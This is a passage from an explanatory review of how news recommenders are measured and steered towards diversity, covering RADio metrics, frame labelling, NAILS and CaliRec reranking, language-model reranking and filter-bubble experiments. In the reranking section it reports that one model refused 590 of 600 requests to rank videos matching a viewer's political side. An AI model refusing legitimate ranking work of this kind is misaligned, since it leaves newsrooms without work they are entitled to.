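- Representation compares the mix of viewpoints in the recommendations with the mix in the supply, or with a target distribution that the editors prefer.
- Alternative voices compares how often people from minority and majority groups appear in the recommendations with how often they appear in the supply.

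A liberal recommender should stay close to the reader's history and can have high fragmentation. Participatory and deliberative recommenders should both have low fragmentation, so that readers have some events in common to discuss. For representation, a participatory recommender reproduces the mix of views in the supply, while a deliberative one gives every view the same share. A critical recommender inverts the mix in the supply, giving the rarest views the most space, and should also have high activation and many alternative voices.

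The original measures used different scales. Activation, for example, ran from −1 to 1, and calibration from zero to infinity. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) therefore expresses all five as the same kind of calculation, with results between 0 and 1. It also gives more weight to articles near the top of the list, which readers are more likely to notice.

### The formula and an example

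Let Q be the distribution of some feature in the recommendations, such as the shares of government and opposition voices, and P the distribution to compare it with. The article in place i gets a weight of 1/i. The weighted share of category x in the recommendations is then

Q*(x) = (sum of 1/i over the articles in category x) / (sum of 1/i over all articles)

If P also comes from a ranked list, such as another reader's recommendations, it gets the same treatment and becomes P*. The supply has no ranking, so there P* is simply P. The rank-weighted divergence is

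D*(P, Q) = Σₓ Q*(x) · f(P*(x) / Q*(x))

and for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Vrijenhoek and colleagues prefer,

f(t) = ½ [(t + 1) log₂(2 / (t + 1)) + t log₂ t]

The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

Suppose half the available articles feature government voices and half feature opposition voices. The recommender picks eight government articles and two opposition articles. Without rank weighting, the government articles contribute 0.8 × f(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.025 and the opposition articles contribute 0.2 × f(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.048, so the divergence is about 0.073.

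With rank weighting, the result depends on where the two opposition articles appear in the list. The ten weights add up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.93. If they are in the last two places, the opposition's weighted share is (1/9 + 1/10) / 2.93, or about 7%.

| Places of the two opposition articles | Opposition's weighted share | Divergence | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any (no rank weighting) | 20% | 0.073 | 0.27 |
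| 1 and 2 | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 2 and 10 | 20% | 0.070 | 0.27 |
| 9 and 10 | 7% | 0.177 | 0.42 |

The same ten articles can thus appear almost perfectly balanced or heavily skewed. The weights make the first article count ten times as much as the tenth, on the assumption that it gets more attention. This is reasonable if readers rarely scroll down, but may be wrong for a page that shows all ten at once.

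The table includes square roots because Vrijenhoek and colleagues report the square root of the divergence, which has the mathematical properties of a distance. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of personalized news recommenders, reports the divergence itself. A score of 0.27 in one study may therefore be equivalent to 0.073 in another, because 0.27 is approximately the square root of 0.073.

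The common scale also has a drawback, because the new measures show the size of a difference but not its direction. A list with eight opposition articles and two government ones would get the same 0.073. The original activation measure did show direction. It was negative if the recommendations were calmer than the supply and positive if they were more emotional.

This matters when a high score is the goal. *D-RDW* (2025) aims for a large divergence from the supply because the Danish news it uses does not mention all parties equally often. But if a supply is 70% government and 30% opposition, a list with no opposition voices diverges more from it (0.169) than an evenly split list does (0.030). An editor who wants equal shares should instead measure the distance from a 50/50 target and aim for zero, as *Recommenders with a mission* originally proposed.

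### Scores for six recommenders

Vrijenhoek and colleagues applied the measures to data on a million Microsoft News users from the autumn of 2019. They compared two simple methods, picking the most popular articles and picking articles at random, with four neural networks trained to predict clicks.

The neural networks recommended articles closer to readers' usual topics, with calibration scores of 0.57 to 0.58, against 0.65 for the popular articles and 0.66 for the random ones. Fragmentation was high for every method, at 0.88 or more. Even recommending the most popular articles gave a score of 0.89, partly because each reader had a different set of candidate articles. High fragmentation therefore does not prove that a ranking algorithm has separated readers.

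The results for representation are harder to explain. The random method scored 0.26 and the others between 0.12 and 0.14, although a random selection should on average resemble the supply. Chance accounts for part of the random method's score. If software draws ten articles at random from a large supply split evenly between two categories, the average score is about 0.11 even without rank weighting, because most draws do not contain exactly five of each. But the other methods' lists were just as short, so chance does not explain why they scored lower.

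In an extended version of *RADio*, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) also computed the measure engineers usually use, the average difference between articles in a list. It barely distinguished the four neural networks, which scored between 0.984 and 0.990. Calibration, one of the newer measures, depends on how narrowly topics are defined. When the researchers replaced broad topics such as sport with narrower ones such as baseball, the average calibration score rose from about 0.6 to 0.8 for the same recommendations.

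### How a story is told

Topics and party mentions don't capture a story's angle, which researchers call a media frame. The ward closure, for example, can be a story about public spending, the safety of mothers or fairness to people without cars. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron, 2025) replaces viewpoints with frames in the RADio formula. The paper uses a standard list of 15 frames, including economic, morality, and health and safety. A classifier built on the language model XLM-RoBERTa labels each article with the frame predicted to be most prominent.

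The researchers used about 65,000 articles from the Brazilian publisher Globo and 21,000 from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, with records of what readers had clicked. They started with a recommender based only on the content of the articles each reader had clicked, then made it favor frames that were less familiar to that reader.

| | Brazil: content only | Brazil: strongest preference for unfamiliar frames | Denmark: content only | Denmark: strongest preference for unfamiliar frames |
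|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration on frames | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Representation on frames | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy (AUC) | 78% | 67% | 61% | 56% |

Accuracy here is the probability that the recommender ranks an article the reader clicked above one the reader did not click, so 50% is chance level. Brazilian readers got up to 1.8 frames each that were absent from their reading history, but Danish readers got only 0.2. The Danes had already read articles with 11.8 different frames on average, compared with 3.8 for the Brazilians, so there were few new frames left to recommend to them.

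In Denmark, representation, which measures divergence from the supply of news, was highest (0.74) when the recommender favored familiar frames, so a large divergence was evidently not a sign of greater variety. Frames also overlap with topics, so a reader who gets a new frame may also get a new subject. Dattawad and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the aim of offering several perspectives on one issue. They used only past clicks, so they cannot show whether real readers would understand an issue better.

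*Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) also uses frames, but turns off rank weighting. It redefines the alternative voices measure as the divergence between the frames in the candidate articles and those in the reader's history, so the measure no longer depends on who is speaking.

### What language models add, and what their errors do

All of these measures depend on labels, and the early labels were crude. In the Microsoft News study, the software used mentions of politicians and parties as a proxy for viewpoints, and classed a person as a minority voice if it could not match the name to a Wikipedia page. By that rule, the ward's midwives would count as minority voices, but so would the health authority's deputy finance director, while a famous Roma politician would not. Vrijenhoek and colleagues themselves call the approach oversimplified.

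A language model can instead apply a definition that an editor writes in plain language. It can label whether an article supports the closure, opposes it or reports both cases, which frame dominates, and whether a midwife speaks or is only talked about by others. The last distinction matters because, as Vrijenhoek and colleagues point out, an article can mention members of a minority without giving their point of view.

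The evidence is strongest for political leaning. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, had a language model rate YouTube videos from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), using a prompt whose ratings correlate at 0.92 with human ratings. Their prompt for topics reached 72% precision and 73% recall. For conspiratorial or extreme content, recall was 88% but precision was only 62%, so more than a third of the videos it flagged were false alarms. The two human annotators' agreement on this task was only 0.44 (kappa) before a third annotator settled their disagreements. These labels describe whole videos, so the results do not show how well a model can identify the speakers in a news article. Labelling speakers by ethnicity or gender also carries risks. For example, Vrijenhoek and colleagues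 warn that systems with only two gender categories misclassify transgender people.

Labelling errors can change a diversity score in either direction. Suppose a labeller confuses government and opposition articles at the same rate e both ways. If the true share of government articles is q, the measured share is

q′ = (1 − e)q + e(1 − q)

If the labeller gets 20% of articles on each side wrong, the 80/20 list appears to be 68/32. The supply still appears to be 50/50, so the unweighted divergence falls from 0.073 to 0.024 and the list looks much more balanced than it is. One-sided errors can have the opposite effect. If the labeller mistakes a quarter of opposition articles for government ones but never the reverse, an even list appears to be 62.5% government, and an editor aiming for 50/50 would adjust a list that was already balanced.

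Editors can label a sample by hand, estimate the error rate e, and recover the true share as q = (q′ − e) / (1 − 2e). This works only if the sample resembles the rest of the articles and the editors agree. The editors in the EBU's test often disagreed when they rated diversity.

The frame study had larger errors than these. Its classifier was right 67% of the time on American articles and 53% of the time on 300 Portuguese-language ones, and it was especially weak on quality of life, morality, and fairness and equality. Yet quality of life was the most common label in the Brazilian data, at 28% of articles, and morality and fairness together made up half of the Danish labels. Dattawad and colleagues report no accuracy figure for Danish, and they advise caution about the divergence scores because of such errors.

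### The political theory behind a score

Even with perfect labels, someone must decide whether views deserve equal space, space in proportion to their support, or extra space because they are rare. These are political positions, though a precise numerical score can make them look technical. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) argues that research on recommenders draws mainly on liberal and deliberative theories and neglects agonism, which is associated with the philosopher Chantal Mouffe. Agonists hold that political conflict is permanent and that a democracy should make it productive instead of seeking a rational consensus. They would also ask who has the power to choose the measure, and whether a newspaper should use a recommender at all.

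Vrijenhoek and colleagues accept part of this objection and describe their measures as simplifications of concepts that scholars have disputed for decades. But a publisher that doesn't choose a theory still applies one by default. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call most current recommenders "inadvertently" liberal because these systems follow individual preferences. A recommender trained on clicks would give the football reader much the same page as the liberal one above, perhaps without the notice about the consultation, and nobody at the newspaper would have had to defend that decision.

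This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that leaving out a diversity measure is neutral, but a weaker one to the agonists, because stating a choice openly does not add their theory to the options or give readers a say.

When a publisher wants to adopt such measures, Vrijenhoek and colleagues recommend that its editors, managers and engineers decide together which feature to measure, which distribution to compare it with, and whether the divergence should be high or low. They also suggest looking beyond the publisher's own supply, for example at competitors' coverage or official figures on the strength of political parties. Recommendations can match the publisher's supply perfectly and still leave out people its reporters have never interviewed, such as midwives.

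## How can a ranking be steered towards editorial goals?

Suppose the local newspaper's editors want politics to make up half of what the app recommends. Someone has to build that target into the ranking, because the recommender otherwise ranks articles by how likely each reader is to click them.

Reranking, which means reordering a list that another system has already produced, is usually easier for the newspaper than training a new recommender. This is because many recommenders learn from one article or one pair of articles at a time, whereas balance is a property of the whole list, as *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) points out.

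The choice of that other system matters too. In *EB-NeRD*, Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2024) had competition entries recommend from the same 250 new articles in the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. Two of the models predicted clicks almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 (0.5 is chance), but articles from the news section made up 0.6% of one model's recommendations and 46% of the other's. Each model ran only once, so the exact figures may be unreliable. However, Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2025), in *Why Design Choices Matter in Recommender Systems*, also stress how much the top entries differed despite similar accuracy. A publisher that compares recommenders only on accuracy could lose most of the news from its recommendations without noticing.

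### Reweighting towards a target

*Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2026) describes NAILS, which multiplies each article's score by a weight that depends on its category. The method needs no retraining.

Let p(i | u) be the recommender's probability that reader u clicks article i, p(c | i) the probability that the article belongs to category c, and p(u) the reader's share of the audience. The joint probability of a category, an article and a reader is then

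p(c, i, u) = p(c | i) · p(i | u) · p(u)

Adding this up over all readers and articles gives p(c), the share of clicks that the recommender predicts for category c. The editors would prefer a different share, t(c).

The derivation depends on one assumption: within each category, the pattern of who clicks what stays the same. In symbols, p(i, u | c) does not change. Only the sizes of the categories do, so the new joint probability is

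q(c, i, u) = p(i, u | c) · t(c) = p(c | i) · p(i | u) · p(u) · t(c) / p(c)

To rank articles for one reader, the software adds this up over the categories and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Because p(u) is the same for every article, it cancels out, which leaves

q(i | u) = w(i) · p(i | u) / Z(u), where w(i) = Σ_c p(c | i) · t(c) / p(c)

and Z(u) is the sum of w(i) · p(i | u) over all the articles. If an article belongs to just one category, its weight is simply the target share divided by the current share.

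Editors can also apply the correction in part. A mixing parameter λ between 0 and 1 combines the two sets of scores:

q_λ(i | u) = λ · q(i | u) + (1 − λ) · p(i | u)

At λ = 0 the ranking stays as it was, and at λ = 1 the correction applies in full.

### An example with three articles

The newspaper's recommender gives politics a share of 0.2 and sport 0.8, and the editors want 0.5 each. Politics articles therefore get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and sports articles 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. One reader has three articles to choose from:

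| Article | Original score | Weight | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ward consultation (politics) | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B: match report (sport) | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.3125 |
| C: transfer rumour (sport) | 0.3 | 0.625 | 0.1875 |

The new scores add up to 1, so Z(u) is 1. For values of λ in between, A scores 0.2 + 0.3λ, B scores 0.5 − 0.1875λ and C scores 0.3 − 0.1125λ. The ward story passes the transfer rumour when λ reaches about 0.24 and the match report when λ reaches about 0.62. The match report stays ahead of the rumour throughout because NAILS keeps each reader's order of preference within a category.

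This reader happens to like politics exactly as much as the average reader, but the football subscriber does not. The subscriber's original scores are 0.05 for the ward story, 0.6 for the match report and 0.35 for the rumour. At λ = 1, these become 0.17, 0.52 and 0.30. The ward story's score more than triples, but the story still ranks last.

The average can also miss the target. Suppose three quarters of readers give politics 5% and the remaining quarter give it 65%, which makes 20% overall. NAILS raises these to 17% and 88%, which average only 35%. The average would reach 50% only if politics enthusiasts grew from 25% of the audience to 46%. Kruse and colleagues acknowledge that the method is approximate because it changes the scores but not the readership. Assuming that the pattern of who reads politics stays fixed is also odd for a newsroom, since the editors are promoting the ward story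 to reach people who don't usually read about politics.

### Building a balanced list one article at a time

Even correct proportions can disappear when software picks the articles with the highest scores. Steck, who worked at Netflix, gives the example of someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. This person may be more likely to watch the tenth most likely romance than any action film, in which case the top ten are all romances. Drawing films at random according to their probabilities would preserve the 70/30 balance on average, but an unlikely film would sometimes appear at the top.

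Steck's own solution, known as CaliRec, scores the list as a whole. It looks for the list that maximizes

(1 − λ) · (sum of the articles' scores) − λ · KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target shares t(c) and the shares r(c) in the list:

KL = Σ_c t(c) · ln(t(c) / r(c))

The divergence is 0 for a perfect match and has no upper limit. If a category is missing from the list, r(c) is 0 and the divergence becomes infinite, so Steck replaces r(c) with a mixture of 99% r(c) and 1% t(c).

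Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CaliRec starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the article that most improves the total. For suitable measures of similarity, the resulting list is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

For the football subscriber, CaliRec picks the match report first. If it then added the transfer rumour, the list would contain no politics and the divergence would be 1.96. Adding the ward story instead brings the divergence to 0 but gives a lower total score. With any λ above about 0.13, CaliRec puts the ward story second, whereas NAILS leaves it third at every setting.

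Steck designed CaliRec to reflect each person's own history, which would give the football subscriber mostly football. Kruse and colleagues instead gave it the same editorial target for every reader. Steck also allows a compromise, in which the target is a weighted average of the person's history and a general distribution. With equal weights and a general distribution containing 50% politics, a reader whose history contains 5% politics would get a target of 27.5%.

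### The test on Ekstra Bladet data

The data come from six weeks in the spring of 2023 and cover more than a million readers and 125,000 articles. Several of the researchers work for the newspaper's publisher. Their base recommender, NRMS, is not a language model but a neural network that learns from readers' click histories. In the competition described in the dataset paper by Kruse and colleagues, NRMS had an AUC of 0.61, barely above the 0.60 from ranking articles by total clicks and far below the best model's 0.89.

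The researchers used two targets. The uniform target gives every category an equal share. The editorial target is the mix of categories among the articles available for recommendation, on the reasoning that editors curate this pool. No editor chose those percentages, so the target reflects what the newsroom publishes more than what it thinks readers should see.

For each of 200,000 simulated visits, the software recommended ten of 155 articles. The deterministic version of NAILS always takes the articles with the highest scores, while the other version draws articles at random according to their scores. The table gives the lowest divergence each method reached for individual readers, averaged over all readers, and the divergence of all their recommendations combined at the same setting. The combined figures are from the conference version of the paper (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2025).

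| | Editorial target: individual readers | Editorial target: all readers combined | Uniform target: individual readers | Uniform target: all readers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRMS alone | 3.80 | 0.277 | 4.87 | 1.450 |
| NAILS, deterministic | 3.42 | 0.054 | 3.16 | 0.066 |
| NAILS, random draws | 2.03 | 0.003 | 2.51 | 0.014 |
| CaliRec | 0.50 | 0.241 | 0.03 | 0.010 |

For individual readers, deterministic NAILS barely moves the ranking towards the editorial target, while CaliRec moves it most of the way. Random draws do better than deterministic NAILS, but mainly because of the randomness. Drawing articles from NRMS's original scores, without any reweighting, already gives 2.06.

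With all readers combined, NAILS does better than CaliRec on the editorial target. The excess sport shown to football fans offsets the shortage shown to politics fans, so the total looks right even though few individual pages do. CaliRec probably has the opposite problem. A list of ten cannot give a category exactly 4%, and if it rounds in the same direction for every reader, the errors add up. The uniform target suits it much better, because nine categories almost fit into ten places. Its score of 0.028 is the best possible, equal to that of a list with two articles from one category and one from each of the others.

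Which column matters depends on the editors' purpose. A publisher that wants to preserve the overall character of its output can use the combined figures, but one that wants every reader to hear about the consultation needs the individual figures. *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* (2023) argues for balance within each session, because people may leave after one bad session before things average out. For a public service broadcaster, its duty to each member of the public is another reason to look at the individual figures.

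The methods also differed in coverage, the share of the 155 articles recommended to at least one reader. NRMS alone covered 88%. With the table's settings for the editorial target, deterministic NAILS covered 92%, CaliRec 85% and random draws 100%. For the uniform target, deterministic NAILS fell to 86% and CaliRec to 77%, because some categories contain few articles and the same few have to fill those categories' slots for every reader.

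Steering had little effect on accuracy. The editorial target slightly raised the AUC for both methods, perhaps because it corrected mistakes NRMS had made about the popularity of whole categories. The uniform target generally lowered it. All the AUCs on the researchers' chart lie between 0.58 and 0.62. However, a recommender whose accuracy is this close to that of a simple popularity ranking has little to lose, and a model that starts at 0.89 could lose more.

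Kruse and colleagues conclude that NAILS has "minimal impact on user engagement", but they tested it offline on old records, so no reader saw a reranked page. They also measured accuracy on real visits, in which readers typically had about ten articles in view, but divergence on simulated visits with 155 articles. Only live tests by publishers can show whether football fans would open a political story if the app placed it higher.

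### Asking a language model to rerank

A language model can follow a goal that an editor states in words, without a category or a target percentage. The software gives the model a summary of what the reader has recently seen, a list of candidates and an instruction, and the model reorders the candidates.

Early results were poor. In *Enhancing Recommendation Diversity by Re-ranking with Large Language Models*, Carraro and Bridge (2024) asked ChatGPT, InstructGPT and two Llama 2 models to make lists of books and anime more diverse. The models did better than random reordering but worse than conventional methods that, like CaliRec, build the list one item at a time. The models also cost more to run than these methods and sometimes recommended items that were not on the lists they were given.

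Ghasemian and colleagues tested newer models on political videos. They used the YouTube viewing records of a US panel from 2021 and 2022. Automated accounts had replayed these histories and saved the recommendations that YouTube displayed beside each video. The researchers cut the histories into overlapping sessions of ten videos and kept those with enough political or social content, which left 9,848 sessions from 97 people. For each session, a model received short summaries of the ten videos and of up to 30 candidate videos.

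The plain prompt told the model to rank the candidates by how well they matched the viewing history. The constrained prompt contained the same text but also told the model to include viewpoints from across the political spectrum where possible, and to rank conspiratorial, extremist or potentially harmful videos lower, even if they seemed relevant. GPT-4o-mini, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight Qwen3.8 each ranked the candidates with both prompts.

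The researchers measured five outcomes:

- Semantic relevance: does the ranking favor the candidate most similar to the video the person watched next?
- Topical relevance: does it favor the main topics of the viewing history?
- Ideological alignment: does it favor videos that share the history's political leaning?
- Ideological diversity: how evenly do the top ten videos spread over five political classes, from strongly left to strongly right?
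- Problematic content: does it favor videos that a classifier has labelled conspiratorial or extremist?

Diversity is the entropy −Σ s · log₂ s, where s is the share of each class. It is 0 if all ten videos belong to one class and 2.32 if the five classes have equal shares. The other four outcomes are AUCs, so 0.5 means that the ranking neither favors nor disfavors such videos.

The main results cover only sessions with a right-leaning history, because too few sessions had a left-leaning history for stable estimates. The table gives each model's figure for the plain prompt first, then for the constrained prompt.

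| | YouTube's order | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic relevance | 0.50 | 0.58 → 0.51 | 0.62 → 0.54 | 0.64 → 0.55 |
| Topical relevance | 0.51 | 0.57 → 0.54 | 0.60 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.55 |
| Ideological alignment | 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.46 | 0.64 → 0.41 | 0.71 → 0.46 |
| Ideological diversity | 1.51 | 1.35 → 1.56 | 1.35 → 1.55 | 1.31 → 1.43 |
| Problematic content | 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.50 → 0.24 | 0.62 → 0.29 |

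### Why plain personalization narrowed the range

The plain prompt did not mention politics, yet all three models moved videos with the viewer's own leaning up the list, and diversity fell. A simpler method, which ranked videos by the similarity of their embeddings to those in the viewing history, had much the same effect. It raised alignment to 0.69 and lowered diversity to 1.29. The local newspaper's recommender works in a similar way, so the problem is not specific to language models. When people watch videos about immigration from a conservative point of view, a system that looks for similar videos tends to match both the topic and the leaning.

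Ghasemian and colleagues built artificial sessions on abortion, immigration and elections to separate topic from political leaning. The models had to choose between videos on the same topic from the opposite side and videos on other topics from the same side. For abortion and immigration, they mostly favored videos on the same topic, even though these presented opposing views. For elections, they relied more on political leaning, probably because election videos also cover many other issues. Ranking by embeddings favored videos on the same topic in all three cases. When every candidate was on the same topic, both methods favored the viewer's side.

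In the newspaper's app, a reader who opens two articles by campaigners against the ward closure might therefore get a third, instead of an interview with an obstetrician who supports larger units.

### What the constraints changed and what they cost

The constrained prompt had its clearest effect on problematic content. In YouTube's order, flagged videos made up 20% of the top five recommendations, with higher positions weighted more heavily. The plain prompt raised this share to 35% with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8, while the constrained prompt lowered it to between 10% and 15%, depending on the model.

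The constrained prompt had a more modest effect on diversity. All three models produced more diverse lists with it than with the plain prompt, but none of these lists differed significantly in diversity from YouTube's own order. The instruction mainly undid the loss of diversity that reranking had caused. A publisher whose front page is already fairly varied might gain no diversity from such a prompt.

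But the constraints also removed most of the models' gain in semantic relevance, and between about 40% and 65% of their gain in topical relevance. Ghasemian and colleagues emphasize that the constrained rankings still matched or slightly exceeded YouTube's on both measures. YouTube is a weak baseline, though, because its order is at chance level on semantic relevance and evidently serves other purposes. In 106 sessions, the video the person watched next was among the candidates, which allows a more direct comparison. For that video, YouTube's order had an AUC of 0.70 and the constrained reranker had 0.59. The comparison favors YouTube, whose recommendations may have influenced what people watched, and with only 18 people the difference could be due to chance. But it does suggest that the constraints may harm the ranking more than the main results imply.

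The models also differed in ways that no one could have predicted from the prompt. Sol did not significantly increase problematic content even under the plain prompt, while GPT-4o-mini, from the same company, did. When the researchers explicitly asked for videos that matched the viewer's political side, Sol refused 590 of 600 requests. Its developer's training seems to restrict how it handles partisan material. A newsroom might welcome that restriction here, but not when it needs the model to rank legitimate opinion pieces during an election campaign.

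### How far the results apply to news publishers

YouTube carries conspiracy videos that a newspaper would never publish, so the largest benefit of the constraints matters less on a publisher's own site than on a platform or aggregator that takes material from many sources. The models also worked from summaries of roughly the first ten minutes of each video, whereas a newspaper could supply whole articles.

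The label for problematic content had a precision of 62%, so some of the videos that the constrained prompt pushed down were probably just strongly partisan. This is a serious weakness if the goal is viewpoint diversity, because a model could reduce its measured harm by demoting legitimate but unpopular opinions. GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels for all three models, including itself. The prompt also asked for both diversity and the demotion of harmful videos, so it is unclear which instruction caused which change.

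As with NAILS, no live viewers took part, so the study shows what the models ranked highly but not what people would have watched or whether a wider range of views would have changed anyone's understanding.

### Choosing between the methods

The two studies used different data and different outcomes, so their scores cannot settle which approach is better. The methods themselves differ in several ways that matter to a newsroom:

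| | NAILS | CaliRec | Language model with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A target for labelled categories; tends to steer the total | A target for labelled categories; steers each reader's list | Any goal that editors can put into words, but no guaranteed proportions |
| Transparency | One visible weight per article | A visible formula, though each choice depends on the earlier ones | A readable instruction, but a hidden calculation |
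| Cost per reader | One multiplication per article | About 1,500 comparisons for ten places and 155 articles | Up to 6,000 words of input for ten past and 30 new items |
| Repeatability | Same result every time, unless it draws at random | Same result every time | May vary between runs, and between models |

The strongest argument for using a language model is the control it gives editors. An editor can ask it to prefer articles that quote people affected by a decision, or to show one story from each side of a dispute before a second from either. Neither formula can do this without a label for every relevant feature. But an editor who asks a model for "more politics" does not know whether that will mean 30% or 60% politics, and has no λ to adjust. The effect of a given λ isn't obvious either, and the same value means different things in NAILS and CaliRec, so editors would need to see sample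 front pages at several settings before choosing one.

If a politician complains about a story's position, the newspaper can reconstruct exactly how NAILS or CaliRec placed it there. If a language model ranked the stories, the newspaper could ask it to explain the ranking, but the explanation might not match the calculation that produced it. The newspaper should rerun its tests whenever it changes language models, since the same prompt had different effects on Sol and GPT-4o-mini.

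Language models are getting cheaper to use and making fewer basic errors. Of the 106 sessions with a direct comparison, Ghasemian and colleagues excluded fewer than 5% for GPT-4o-mini because it left out a candidate they needed, and fewer than 1% for the two newer models. But prompting a model for every visit by every reader still costs far more than arithmetic. Other methods with editor-set targets also need little computing power. *D-RDW* finds articles by following random paths through the links between readers and the articles they have read, then reranks them towards targets for sentiment and mentions of political parties. It needed less computing power than the neural recommenders in the same test.

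A newspaper can also have a language model read each article once, when it appears, and label its topic, its viewpoint and who gets to speak. NAILS or CaliRec then uses those labels to rank the articles for each reader. The number of language model calls depends on how many articles the newspaper publishes, not on how many people read them, and editors can correct a wrong label before it affects anyone's page.

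NAILS can also account for a model's uncertainty about an article's topic. If the model assigns an article on public funding for a football stadium a 70% probability of being politics and 30% of being sport, the article's weight in the earlier example would be 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 0.625, or about 1.94. But to make sure the football subscriber sees the ward story, the newspaper would do better to use CaliRec or reserve a place for the story on every front page until the consultation closes.

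## Does personalization trap readers in filter bubbles?

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser warned that algorithms that learn people's preferences narrow what each person sees and separate people into different information environments. The football subscriber who never sees the ward story would be an example.

Researchers still disagree about how well this warning has held up. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), a paper on recommender design, reports that Pariser's thesis "has held up well empirically". By contrast, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, cite several studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles. Part of the disagreement comes from the term itself, which covers at least four claims:

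- Personalization narrows the range of topics each reader sees.
- Personalization narrows the range of viewpoints each reader sees.
- Personalization leaves readers with less in common.
- Personalization changes readers' opinions, for example by making them more extreme or more hostile to the other side.

Any of these can be true without the others. If the newspaper showed everyone the same ten articles, all favoring the health authority, readers would share the same news but get only one viewpoint. A reader could also see only the campaigners' side for months without changing their mind about anything.

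### Readers' own choices

The main alternative explanation is that people narrow their own news. Even with a printed newspaper, which gives every reader the same stories, the football subscriber might turn straight to the sports pages.

There is good evidence that people's own choices affect what they see online. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) review research on social media and video in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Like-minded sources supply a significant share of what people see on Facebook, but algorithmic personalization accounts for the smaller part of this. On YouTube, people often reach political videos through links on other websites, and those who watch extreme channels tend to subscribe to them already. In one test, automated accounts with a history of watching extremist videos switched to moderate ones, and YouTube's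 recommendations soon stopped reflecting that history.

Choice and personalization also reinforce each other, because clicks train the recommender and its recommendations influence the next clicks. Researchers cannot separate the two effects using records of what people read. They can do so by randomly assigning readers to different rankings, so that the groups start with similar habits. The result still depends on what personalization is compared with. A personalized page may offer more variety than a page of the most popular stories but less than one an editor has carefully put together.

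### A lightly personalized front page

*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) describes a personalization experiment at the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten*. The experiment ran for 34 days from the end of November 2023 and included about 58,000 subscribers who used the mobile version.

Editors chose the pool of eligible articles, placed the first four stories by hand and fixed three or four more further down. Software ranked the rest. For the control group, half of an article's score came from its popularity, a quarter from its recency and initial news value, and a quarter from how often readers had clicked it on the front page. For the other group, a personal score p, which estimated the article's relevance to the reader from the last 21 days of clicks, made up 20% of the total. If g is the article's score in the control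 group, its new score was

0.8g + 0.2p

The general score g and the personal score p both run from 0 to 100. If the ward story's general score is 10 points higher than a transfer rumour's, the rumour needs a personal score more than 40 points higher to overtake it. If the gap in general scores is more than 25 points, the rumour cannot overtake the ward story.

| | Not personalized | Personalized |
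|---|---|---|
| Share of displayed articles that readers clicked | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Articles displayed per reader over the test | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Clicks per reader over the test | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Different articles displayed to the group per day | 142 | 245 |
| Average displays per article per day | 142 | 72 |
| Concentration of displays across sections | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Concentration of clicks across sections | 0.552 | 0.542 |

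The click rate rose mainly because readers scrolled past fewer articles, while clicks per reader grew by only about 1%. The concentration figures are Gini coefficients, which are 0 if every section gets an equal share and close to 1 if one section gets nearly everything. Personalization therefore spread attention a little more evenly over the newspaper's sections. Holzleitner and colleagues interpret this as a gain in diversity and expect it to make readers better informed in the long run.

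But the Gini coefficients describe each group as a whole, and the total can be balanced even when individual pages are one-sided, as happened with NAILS. The test shows that personalization did not concentrate the audience on a few sections, but it does not measure whether individual readers saw a wider or narrower range.

A more even spread also doesn't necessarily benefit the sections editors care most about. The Oslo news section fell from third to eighth by number of displays. Politics dropped out of the top ten and football entered it, though the debate section rose from eighth to sixth. An editor who wanted readers to hear about a local consultation might not consider this an improvement.

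Holzleitner and colleagues also say that showing less popular articles protects against filter bubbles, because it weakens the loop in which popular stories become more popular. But two readers probably had fewer of these articles in common, because 245 were in circulation instead of 142 and each was displayed half as often. Everyone still got the stories that editors placed by hand, which limited the loss of common ground. The analysis excludes those stories and any article that nobody clicked.

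Several of the researchers work for *Aftenposten*'s owner, Schibsted, which put the system into production after the test. The results apply to a personal weight of 20% and could be quite different for a publisher that relies more heavily on personalization.

### AI answers at the Washington Post

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, on search at *The Washington Post*. It analyzes records of 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's site during 38 days in October and November 2024. The newspaper randomly assigned each reader to one of two groups at their first search. The control group of 26,639 got an ordinary list of results. The other 10,922 also got an AI answer above the list, with links to up to five articles from the same archive.

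The researchers used software to sort 370,654 articles into 58 topics. An article could span several topics, so reading one that was 60% about health and 40% about transport added 0.6 to a reader's total for health and 0.4 to their total for transport. The researchers defined shared information as the 14 topics that the most people in the control group had read about.

To measure breadth, they calculated each reader's effective number of topics,

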